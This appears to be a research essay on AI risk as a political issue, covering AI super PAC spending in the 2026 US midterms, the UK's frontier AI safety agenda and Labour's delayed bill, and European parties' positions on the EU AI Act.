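The best estimate is that AI groups spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. This is consistent with White's totals of $250 million for AI and crypto combined and $170 million for crypto, which leave about $80 million for AI. The estimate excludes state races, for which Meta set up its own super PACs. Crypto groups spent almost as much on the Ohio Senate race as AI groups spent on all their congressional races.

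The fundraising figures are harder to reconcile. The larger totals for Leading the Future include its affiliates, one of which is a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, and may include pledges such as Brockman's. Adding up each committee's receipts would count some money twice, because Leading the Future moved $20 million to affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

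Estimates for the New York race differ for similar reasons. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks, and Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Rogelberg reaches $27 million by including smaller safety groups, which brings the total in support of Bores to $19 million. By any of these counts, this primary accounted for between a quarter and a third of all AI super PAC spending on congressional races.

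Grouping crypto with AI can also give a false impression of who lost. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) described the two industries as having "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March, but most of the failure was crypto's. Crypto groups spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic Senate nomination, but failed. Leading the Future's only losing candidate up to July was Jesse Jackson Jr., in a House race. A few cases don't fit either category. For example, the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back, which mainly wants to regulate AI.

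### Did the threat keep candidates quiet?

Politicians who avoid a subject out of fear have little reason to admit it, so it is hard to tell why they are silent. The closest thing to direct evidence of such fear is that some possible Democratic presidential candidates ignored a question about pausing AI in August 2026, but they could have had many reasons not to answer.

Industry money does not seem to have been the main reason Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg kept quiet in August. Both called for federal regulation after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, when Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in the bank. Their risk of being attacked had hardly changed in those few weeks, but speaking out had become much more rewarding. At least for prominent Democrats, the threat of an attack was too weak to outweigh a large news story.

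Further down the ballot, some candidates openly defied the industry. Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had blocked in Utah, attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money while running for the state Senate, and won his Republican primary in June. Axios concluded that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". Fiefia and Bores are not typical, however, because both were already known for AI bills and could hardly have avoided the subject. Industry money would mainly deter politicians who had not yet taken a position, and they don't appear in stories about candidates who defied the industry.

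Research on campaigns gives politicians some reason to worry less about industry money. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or in person. Most voters already had a party, and the best estimate of the contact's effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

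But few of the experiments tested television ads, on which super PACs spend much of their money, and other studies have found that television can shift some votes in races for Congress. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. In the earlier formula, the number of votes lost to an attack is therefore probably small in a general election but could be substantial in a primary. This suggests that Leading the Future was sensible to choose a primary for its first attack, and that the $4.8 million it spent in South Carolina was a poor investment.

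The chance of an attack was also low. AI super PACs spent money in 68 of about 470 House and Senate races, mostly to support candidates. By July, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates and opposed one. A candidate who looked only at that record would have put her risk well below the 1 in 6 at which the invented candidate fell silent. She might still have worried about being made the next example, particularly in the months when Leading the Future had over $100 million and had spent hardly any of it.

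The industry may have had more success with the details of legislation, which few voters follow. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. The timing suggests the campaign may have influenced the decision, but governors evidently listen to AI companies even without the threat of a super PAC, since California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, before Leading the Future existed.

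Financial support did not guarantee agreement either. Leading the Future helped fund a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he broke with Trump over who should regulate AI. It also supported Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. By June, Vlasto was describing his candidates as supporters of "strong and smart guardrails". That may have been only better marketing, but the group would not have needed it if it had frightened politicians away from regulation.

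By the autumn of 2026, industry money seems to have failed to deter Democrats from campaigning on AI regulation. It is less clear whether it deterred Republicans. Most of them have stayed quiet about AI risk, but that may be partly because they fear Trump, who can end their careers while spending less than any super PAC.

### When the help comes from an AI company

Public First's money made it safer to campaign on AI safety, but it also gave opponents something to attack. Lasher rebuked Anthropic and OpenAI together, as if they had been competing to buy the same seat. Voters who dislike AI companies might not care that one of them wants stricter rules, and an opponent can easily describe a safety advocate as Anthropic's candidate.

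Someone who trusts Anthropic more could reply that its interests overlap with the public's here, since it is asking for rules that would bind its own products. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but the rules could also burden Anthropic less than its competitors, and a candidate would struggle to explain all this in a 30-second ad. Friendly money therefore helps a candidate less than the same amount from a source voters like. In the invented example, it would win back fewer than 1,500 votes.

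Guardrails Alliance has less of this problem because it describes itself as a group of workers and activists. Some of its donors work at OpenAI, but they are opposing their own company's president, so it is harder to portray them as acting for their employer. However, the group is much smaller than Public First. Candidates who want protection from a well-funded attack may have to choose between a large sum from Public First, whose funding source is more awkward, and a small sum from Guardrails Alliance.

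A party that made AI risk its signature issue would face the same choice on a larger scale. Democrats have run against corruption and the influence of technology billionaires, which would be harder to keep doing while a frontier AI company helped pay for their campaigns.

### What the two sides may do in 2028

Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the midterms. Hashim and Irwin expect its remaining donors to regroup around a new plan for 2028 that is "likely much more partisan". That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the group lost Democratic donors and gained few Democratic allies when it tried to support both parties. The $20 million would buy little in a presidential election, but it could pay for two or three more attacks as large as the one on Bores.

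The safety groups have more momentum. Tomorrow Together is already working on messages about AI for future campaigns, and Public First is trying to win over conservatives. Public First's help would be most valuable to Republicans who want AI rules, since Trump and the industry may both oppose these candidates in their primaries.

If the industry concentrates its spending on Republicans, it could push the parties further apart on AI. Republican candidates would have another reason to avoid the subject, while a Democrat in a primary might welcome an attack from AI investors as proof of independence. Democrats could then become known for AI risk more easily, but they would have more trouble finding the Republican votes needed to pass a law over Trump's veto.

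## The UK Conservatives: a frontier AI safety agenda that did not become an election issue

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government took AI risk more seriously in 2023 than almost any other government. It funded safety research, set up the first state body to test frontier models and persuaded 28 countries to sign a warning about catastrophic harm. The Conservatives barely mentioned any of this in the July 2024 general election. Labour promised stricter rules and won, but more than two years later it had not passed them.

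### What Sunak's government did

The agenda began partly as an attempt to keep up with American companies. In April 2023 ministers announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes the taskforce's job as accelerating Britain's capability in systems like ChatGPT, including their safe development.

Safety became more central in June, when ministers chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. In a *Financial Times* essay two months earlier, he had called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, an arrangement modelled on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. By September ministers were calling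 Hogarth's group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger at the Royal Society on 26 October. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He quoted a statement by leading researchers that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale 2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for him.

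But Sunak also told people not to lose sleep over extinction, and pointed out that some experts thought it would never happen. He spent much of the speech on new jobs, better public services and medical treatments. That was a responsible way to describe an uncertain danger, but it was nearly the opposite of campaigning on the issue, which requires convincing voters that the problem is urgent.

A week later Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The first of the five objectives the government had given Parliament for the summit was a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI, and it largely achieved this. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. TIME reports that AI companies also promised to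 share models with governments before releasing them. Neither the declaration nor the promise was legally binding.

Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. According to TIME, it had about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. The UK government also promised it priority access to a new national supercomputer in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

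But Sunak chose not to legislate. He argued that Britain should encourage innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. A white paper in March 2023 had left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, which were to follow five principles with no legal force.

Ministers moved slightly towards binding AI rules in February 2024. *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024), a comparison of the parties by the law firm CMS, describes how they accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory rules. They also set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose systems. But they wanted to understand the risks better first, and Sunak called the election in May before they had proposed a bill.

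Learning about the technology before regulating it was a reasonable plan in 2023, when hardly any government employed people who could test a frontier model. But it left the institute dependent on companies' permission, and it meant that Conservative MPs never had to cast a difficult vote on AI risk. The Conservatives had shown only one of the five signs that a party has adopted an issue, a leader who raised it repeatedly.

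### What the 2024 manifestos promised

Five parties campaigned across most of Britain in the 2024 election. The table draws on CMS's comparison and the Conservative and Labour manifestos.

| Party | Main promise relevant to frontier AI | Prominence |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | More computing power, partly for research into safe AI | In a section on innovation, but not in the foreword or the list of main pledges |
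| Labour | Binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models | Half a sentence, and not among the party's six "first steps" |
| Liberal Democrats | A regulatory framework for AI in every sector, and international standards for testing and audit | Alongside promises on privacy and facial recognition |
| Greens | A "precautionary" approach to regulation, in line with Europe's | Only in the long version of the manifesto |
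| Reform UK | None | AI not mentioned |

Sunak's foreword to *The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2024* (2024) discusses foreign conflicts, illegal migration and economic shocks but does not mention AI. Eight months earlier, he had called AI one of the greatest tests of leadership the country faced. The 24 "bold actions" that follow the foreword include filling potholes and banning mobile phones in schools. The innovation section describes Britain as "already leading global work on AI safety", but does not say whether a Conservative government planned to regulate frontier companies.

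Journalists disagreed about how much the Conservatives had written on AI. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) reported that the subject "features heavily", while ITPro's *Conservative Party outlines tech sector plans in new manifesto* (2024) found that the term came up infrequently. The disagreement hardly matters for AI risk, because most of the promises were about using AI, such as to give doctors more time with patients or make the civil service more efficient.

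Labour came closest to a policy on AI risk. Computer Weekly quotes its promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The second half of that sentence promised to ban making sexually explicit deepfakes. The commitment was specific and The Independent gave it its own news story, but Labour's six first steps covered subjects such as border security, energy bills and teachers (Labour Party, 2024).

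The smaller parties were mostly interested in other aspects of AI. The Liberal Democrats wanted to halt police use of facial recognition, and Autonomy's *Manifesto Review* highlights their proposal for citizens' assemblies on how the state uses algorithms. The Greens promised to protect workers whose jobs changed because of AI. Their precautionary approach could have led to strict rules for frontier models, but they didn't explain what it would require of the companies building them.

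Voters could have chosen between the parties on AI, but few would have looked hard enough to find the differences. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* recommended the Greens to readers worried about AI's environmental impact and the Conservatives to those who wanted faster innovation.

### Why the parties said so little

The simplest explanation is that AI had low salience for voters. Pollsters found throughout the campaign that voters were mainly concerned about the economy, the National Health Service and immigration. British voters do worry about AI. In the study *UK Compass*, 74 percent of them thought AI would reduce the number of jobs and 57 percent worried about its effect on personal freedom. But the study also found that people mostly encounter AI through things like prices, job applications and medical appointments, often without thinking of it as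 AI.

Low salience can't fully explain this, because Sunak was willing to campaign on subjects that few voters were asking about. The Conservatives were roughly 20 points behind Labour when he called the election, so they had strong reason to raise new issues. In the first week he proposed compulsory national service for 18-year-olds, which had hardly featured in British politics for decades. He could have tried the same with AI, where he had a record to point to.

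Agreement between the main parties probably helps explain why Sunak didn't warn voters about powerful AI. National service at least separated the Conservatives from Labour, but Labour's promise on AI closely resembled what Conservative ministers had suggested in February, as CMS points out. If Sunak had raised the issue, Labour could have agreed and asked why he hadn't passed a law.

The parties did disagree about how to make AI safe. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2024) contrasts the voluntary commitments that Conservative ministers had secured from AI companies with Labour's plan for legal requirements. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had earlier gone further and called for a dedicated AI regulator, according to the University of York. Labour could have campaigned on this difference, but that would have drawn attention to one of the few areas where the government had a good international reputation.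 Labour also had no need to, because it was winning easily on other issues.

Another explanation is that the agenda belonged more to Sunak and his advisers than to the Conservative Party. Hogarth's taskforce was set up to report to the top of government, and no important group of Conservative donors, members or MPs had demanded it. AI risk was therefore what David Karol calls a "groupless" issue. Sunak could take it up quickly, and nobody complained when it disappeared from the campaign.

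The lack of a party base helps explain what happened after Sunak had gone, when no organised part of the party had a reason to defend his approach to AI or claim credit for it. It doesn't explain why he left AI out of his foreword, since he was still leader and could have included it.

Finally, voters judged the government on other issues. After 14 years in power, the Conservatives won 121 of the 650 seats, their worst result ever, following scandals in Downing Street, Liz Truss's disastrous 2022 budget and a long squeeze on living standards. These problems explain the defeat, but they don't explain the silence about AI, because an unpopular government still chooses what to talk about and might have welcomed a subject on which it had done well.

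The best-supported explanation is that few people were thinking about AI and the two main parties agreed about it, so neither could have gained much by drawing attention to it. Timing may also have mattered, since the election came only about 15 months after the taskforce's launch and a party's reputation usually takes much longer to form.

### Labour's missing bill

The new Labour government repeated its promise within two weeks of taking office, in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament. It said it would seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but its list of planned bills for that session did not include one on AI.

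Ministers then kept delaying the bill. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that it would be put off for at least another year because ministers wanted a larger bill that would also settle whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. The copyright dispute was between technology companies and musicians and publishers, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. Ministers made a fairly narrow promise on AI risk much harder to keep by tying it to that dispute.

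In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a retreat from work on some kinds of harm, and many people took it as a retreat from AI safety, but catastrophic misuse remained at the centre of the institute's work and its researchers continued to study loss of control.

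Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle in September 2025, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that Britain would succeed with AI only if it was a top priority for the government, and that "this has not been the case so far". Her criticism is easier to believe because it covers a period when she was responsible for the policy herself.

Labour, meanwhile, was more interested in getting people to use AI. Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's former chief of staff, has argued that democracies will fall behind if they don't embrace it. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* quotes him describing the divide as "democrats against authoritarians" rather than left against right. A government with this view can still regulate frontier companies, but it is likely to worry more about adopting AI too slowly.

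### Pressure for a ban

Andy Burnham became Labour leader and prime minister in 2026, and soon faced demands to go much further than the 2024 promise. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the bill with similar efforts in the United States, where Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their own bill later that month.

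More than 70 MPs and peers then signed a letter, published by the campaign group ControlAI, asking Burnham to support Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

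The impressive range of signatories also shows how little the issue had to do with party. A letter signed by both the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith doesn't help voters tell their parties apart. Signing also had few consequences, because the bill was unlikely to become law. Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills very rarely pass without government support, which this one lacked.

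Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). His reason was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

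John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on copyrighted work without permission risks being sued by the owners, which is different from committing a crime. A developer with enough money could also buy licences. More importantly, superintelligence built abroad by an American or Chinese company would still endanger Britain. This is a good argument for an international agreement, but Narayan was using it against a domestic law.

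PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that the minister wanted the government to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Yet within weeks the government was seeking stronger powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that ministers added in October to their proposals for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies were based.

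If Parliament passes that clause, it could do more about AI risk than the bill Labour promised but never introduced. But it would be a poor way to build a reputation on the issue, because voters are unlikely to notice a late addition to a cyber security law, and ministers made little effort to publicise it.

### Burnham's "line in the sand"

Burnham spoke far more publicly about the subject. He had promised in his September conference speech to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was close to improving itself with little human involvement, and that countries had to draw a "line in the sand" to keep people in control.

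He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute's staff were very unsure, but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that they saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that those methods would work on more powerful systems.

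The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for an international "Manchester Compact":

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

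Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The recent Budget included £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Much of that will go on ordinary security, which was easy to justify after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

Burnham's plan looks a lot like Sunak's. Both men proposed an international agreement, more testing by the institute and voluntary cooperation from companies. Burnham told the committee that Sunak deserved credit for establishing the institute, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Prime ministers do not usually praise a defeated opponent for work on an issue they hope to claim for their own party. Burnham seems to have been speaking more as the host of next year's G20 than as a party leader.

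Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who published the transcript, chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members had just examined the weaknesses of the voluntary approach. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British policy. For example, the government has no legal right of access to models, and companies don't have to report serious incidents. The committee also wanted better protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop dangerous development. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work, which companies can easily do when cooperation is voluntary.

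### Where the parties stand in late 2026

On 4 December, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) examined how the parties differ on AI, a question that would have made little sense during the 2024 campaign. The parties are still not clearly divided. Labour's leader warns about loss of control, while one of its ministers thinks Westminster worries too much. The party has also made building data centres quickly a national priority.

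The Conservatives have moved away from Sunak's emphasis on AI safety. Kemi Badenoch, the party's leader, warned in July that AI companies "won't come here" if Britain regulates too much, and was also concerned about high energy costs and weak capital markets (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). She has not exactly reversed Sunak's policy, since he also opposed hasty regulation, but he had presented safety as a reason for companies to come to Britain.

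The Greens have so far focused on a more familiar issue, the environmental effects of data centres. In August their leader, Zack Polanski, called on Burnham to pause data centre construction, and Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres* (2026) reports that his reasons were water shortages and environmental damage. The Greens may have the most receptive audience for strict regulation, because *UK Compass* found that voters who abandon Labour but still trust the state to act tend to move to them.

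The same study found that former Labour voters who no longer trust the state to act tend to move to Reform UK, which takes more than a third of the vote in the closest seats. A promise of tougher inspections by a government institute is unlikely to win many of them back. The Liberal Democrats face fewer obstacles. Some of their politicians signed the letter on superintelligence and two of their MPs sit on Byrne's committee, so the party could ask for binding rules without contradicting anything it promised in 2024.

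Labour is still better placed than the other parties to make AI risk its own issue, because only it can pass a law. If it hasn't passed one by the next general election, due by August 2029, its opponents can cite its 2024 manifesto against it.

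## Why European parties have not competed over AI risk

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the companies that build the most powerful models, the kind of law that Britain's Labour Party promised but has not passed. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The large parties had agreed on rules before any smaller party tried to win votes by demanding them, and AI was not a prominent issue when Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024.

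### How new issues enter politics with many parties

William Riker argued that the losing party in a two-party system has a reason to raise a new issue. But most European countries have several parties and coalition governments, so an opposition party that hopes to join the next coalition has to be more careful about raising one, because it might put off the partners it will need.

Hobolt and de Vries (2015), in *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*, expected new issues to come from parties with little to lose, meaning those that have never governed, lost votes at the last election or stand far from the average party on the left-right scale. They also expected such a party to pick an issue on which its own members agree and its position is close to the average voter's.

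They tested this on European integration, using data on 160 parties in 14 western European countries from 1984 to 2006. Their measure of how far a party acts as an issue entrepreneur is a simple product:

entrepreneurship = importance the party gives the issue × its distance from the average party

Experts rated the importance of integration from 1 to 5 and placed each party on a seven-point scale for or against it. The results supported the theory, and parties losing on the old issues were the most likely to raise integration.

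Invented figures show how the same formula would apply to AI risk. A party that gives the issue an importance of 4 and wants rules 3 points stricter than the average party scores 12. If its rivals then move to within half a point of its position, its score falls to 2 because it no longer stands out, even though it talks about AI as much as before.

De Vries and Hobolt (2020) argue in *Challenger Parties and Populism* that a challenger, meaning a party that has not governed, gains most from an issue that its larger rivals can't easily adopt. Immigration, European integration and the environment suited challengers because these issues did not fit the usual left-right argument and threatened to split the large parties.

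Large parties still have to respond. Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, argued that their response changes how much attention an issue gets and which party voters connect with it. They have three options:

- They can dismiss the issue, which tells voters that it doesn't matter.
- They can adopt the challenger's position, and perhaps take over the issue.
- They can oppose the challenger, which draws attention to the issue and strengthens the challenger's claim to it.

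Meguid found support for this theory in the votes that green and radical right parties won in 17 western European countries between 1970 and 2000. Later evidence for the second option is weaker. *Does accommodation work?* (Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi, 2022) examined 108 elections up to 2017 and found no sign that large parties weakened the radical right by moving towards its position on immigration. If anything, the large parties that moved lost more voters to it.

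That finding may not apply to AI risk. The losses were clearest where the radical right was already well established, so voters knew which party had held the position first. No European party has that kind of reputation on AI risk, so a large party that took up the subject early would not be copying a rival.

### Which parties could be the challenger?

Green parties have a long history of opposing dangerous technologies, and the German Greens grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. But Greens have governed in Germany, Austria, Ireland and Finland, so they have to consider their coalition partners. Liberals have even more to lose by campaigning on AI risk, since they often join governments and tend to have close ties to business.

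The theory suggests that the radical left and the radical right are more likely to take up AI risk. Both are usually out of power and already attack distant elites. The heads of American AI companies fit that description well. The radical right also has many voters in jobs that machines might take.

The best evidence on what these parties say is Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026). They collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, most of them European, between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model picked out 5,317 speeches about AI and work, roughly one in 285. It then recorded whether each described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted to do. A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model about relevance in 98 percent of them.

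Chueri and Törnberg found that no family of parties owned the subject in terms of attention. What they said about it differed a great deal:

- Among radical left speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten described AI as a threat to work, and their most common response was regulation or restriction.
- Greens leaned towards seeing a threat, but were evenly split between restricting AI and promoting it.
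- Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally and leaned towards promoting AI.
- Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right all mentioned opportunity in at least 80 percent of such speeches.

Radical right parties are surprisingly enthusiastic about AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties view it through their existing concern with national strength and worry about falling behind.

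These speeches were about jobs, so they can't show what the same politicians think about losing control of AI, but they suggest why AI has been a poor issue for challengers so far. The parties divide over AI and work along much the same left-right lines as on other economic questions, and De Vries and Hobolt would expect a challenger to gain most from an issue that cuts across those lines. AI risk might do that better. In Britain, for example, politicians from the Labour left and the Conservative Party have backed a ban on superintelligence.

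### The dispute over the most powerful models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as choosing job applicants. It had few rules for general-purpose models, which can do thousands of different things. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament added duties for the makers of such models in June 2023.

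National governments, which also have to agree to EU laws, then nearly removed these rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that these companies follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. They argued that Europe should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. France had a promising AI company in Mistral, whose advisers included a former digital minister, Cédric O, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

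Resistance in France, Germany and Italy crossed party lines. President Macron's centrists governed France. Social Democrats, Greens and liberals governed Germany, and Robert Habeck, a Green, ran the economy ministry, which shared responsibility for the Act. Italy's coalition ranged from the centre-right to the radical right. Together, the three governments included parties from every political group in the European Parliament except the Left, and most of those groups wanted binding rules.

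Negotiators reached a compromise in December. All general-purpose models must meet some transparency rules, and stricter duties apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. The dangers listed in the Act's preamble include help with chemical and biological weapons and problems in keeping a model under human control.

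The EU had a binding law on AI risk, but the dispute over it had mostly been between governments and Parliament. A party whose ministers had resisted the rules in November could hardly campaign on them in June. Hobolt and de Vries argue that this kind of internal division is one of the main things that stop a party from taking up an issue.

### How the groups voted

In the European Parliament, national parties with similar views sit together in groups. The table shows how each group's members voted in March 2024 on the Act (HowTheyVote.eu, *Artificial Intelligence Act*) and in June 2026 on a law to delay and simplify parts of it (HowTheyVote.eu, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

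| Group | Politics | AI Act, 2024 (for / against / abstained) | Delay, 2026 (for / against / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | Centre-right | 153 / 1 / 4 | 167 / 0 / 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 129 / 0 / 1 | 114 / 4 / 11 |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | 80 / 2 / 7 | 57 / 0 / 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 58 / 6 / 0 | 35 / 2 / 9 |
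| European Conservatives and Reformists | Right-wing, critical of the EU | 38 / 8 / 13 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
| Identity and Democracy | Radical right | 41 / 1 / 11 | No longer existed |
| Patriots for Europe | Radical right | Did not yet exist | 20 / 6 / 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Radical right | Did not yet exist | 0 / 0 / 22 |
| The Left | Radical left | 4 / 21 / 4 | 8 / 31 / 2 |
| Members without a group | Mixed | 20 / 7 / 9 | 9 / 14 / 5 |

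When the European Parliament voted on the AI Act in 2024, it was supported by about 90% or more of voting members in each of the four largest pro-EU groups, and by most of the radical right. No large group was visibly split, so a challenger party had no obvious division to exploit.

Many politicians wanted credit for the AI Act. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had steered it, wrote "Democracy one, Lobby zero". The Socialists and Democrats said their members were the main reason the law had passed, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). They had a fair case, since one of their members, Brando Benifei of Italy, had co-led the negotiations. But the other co-leader, Dragoș Tudorache of Romania, was a liberal, and the centre-right had voted for the Act almost unanimously.

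The Left is the only group that mostly opposed both the Act in 2024 and the delay to it in 2026. These votes are consistent if its members thought the Act was too weak. However, Left politicians had complained mainly about surveillance, such as police use of facial recognition, and much less about frontier models. The group also cast only 41 of the 654 votes in June 2026.

### What the parties promised in 2024

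The European Parliament election of June 2024 was a natural time for a party to claim AI risk as its issue. Anne Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach studied the manifestos of European parties and of national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the European Parliament. *New Issue, Old Topics?* (2025), a summary by CAIS, the German research centre where Goldmann works, reports that AI was not a prominent campaign issue. Left-leaning parties concentrated on regulation and AI's effects on society, while right-leaning parties stressed economic opportunity. Nearly all parties endorsed ethics, transparency and human-centred AI.

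The manifestos contain phrases that sound like concerns about AI risk. According to IO+'s *What do EU parties' election manifestos say about innovation and technology?*, the socialists' manifesto refers to keeping a "human in control" but connects this principle with protecting citizens and workers. The centre-right stressed innovation and the technological lead of China and the United States, according to Bird & Bird's *European Political Parties set out their digital priorities for 2024-2029*.

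The Greens came closest to warning of catastrophe. A draft of their manifesto acknowledged that AI could bring "tremendous risks for humanity". The French Greens proposed an amendment to this passage (Europe Ecologie - Les Verts, *AM-354-1 to S 5.3*), but it seems to have changed only the name of the technology, to "the new tech commonly known as 'Artificial intelligence'". Few voters would have noticed the passage in any case, since the Greens' final manifesto ran to 20,211 words (Jacques Delors Institute, 2024). Identity and Democracy did not publish a manifesto.

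Even a voter looking for differences between the parties on AI risk could have trouble finding them. In *Have any parties in the current European Parliamentary* (2024), a question on the online forum LessWrong, someone worried about extinction from AI asked whether any party had made public statements on the subject. They had found the vote on the AI Act but weren't sure how to interpret it.

Ursula von der Leyen, the centre-right president of the European Commission, raised the risk of extinction from AI personally but, like Rishi Sunak, did not make it her party's issue. In September 2023 she quoted the same statement about extinction that Sunak would use six weeks later. Her programme for a second term, *Europe's Choice* (2024), concentrated on giving European companies computing power and getting businesses to use AI.

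### Delaying the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the changes that Parliament approved the following June. They were meant to reduce burdens on companies and allow more time for technical standards, according to EPRS's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The deadline for high-risk systems sold on their own to comply moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The new law also bans "nudifier" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

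A party that wanted to make AI risk its signature issue could have presented the delay to certain AI rules as a surrender to the industry, but the large groups gave it little chance. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who helped lead the work, was glad to have found a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Adding the nudifier ban also made the package harder to attack, because anyone who voted against the package would also be voting against a measure to stop sexual abuse.

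The delay mainly concerned uses of AI such as hiring and left the duties on makers of frontier models in place, so it gave parties little occasion to argue about catastrophic risk. The vote is also limited evidence of members' views on that risk, because a member could support the delay and still want very strict rules for frontier AI.

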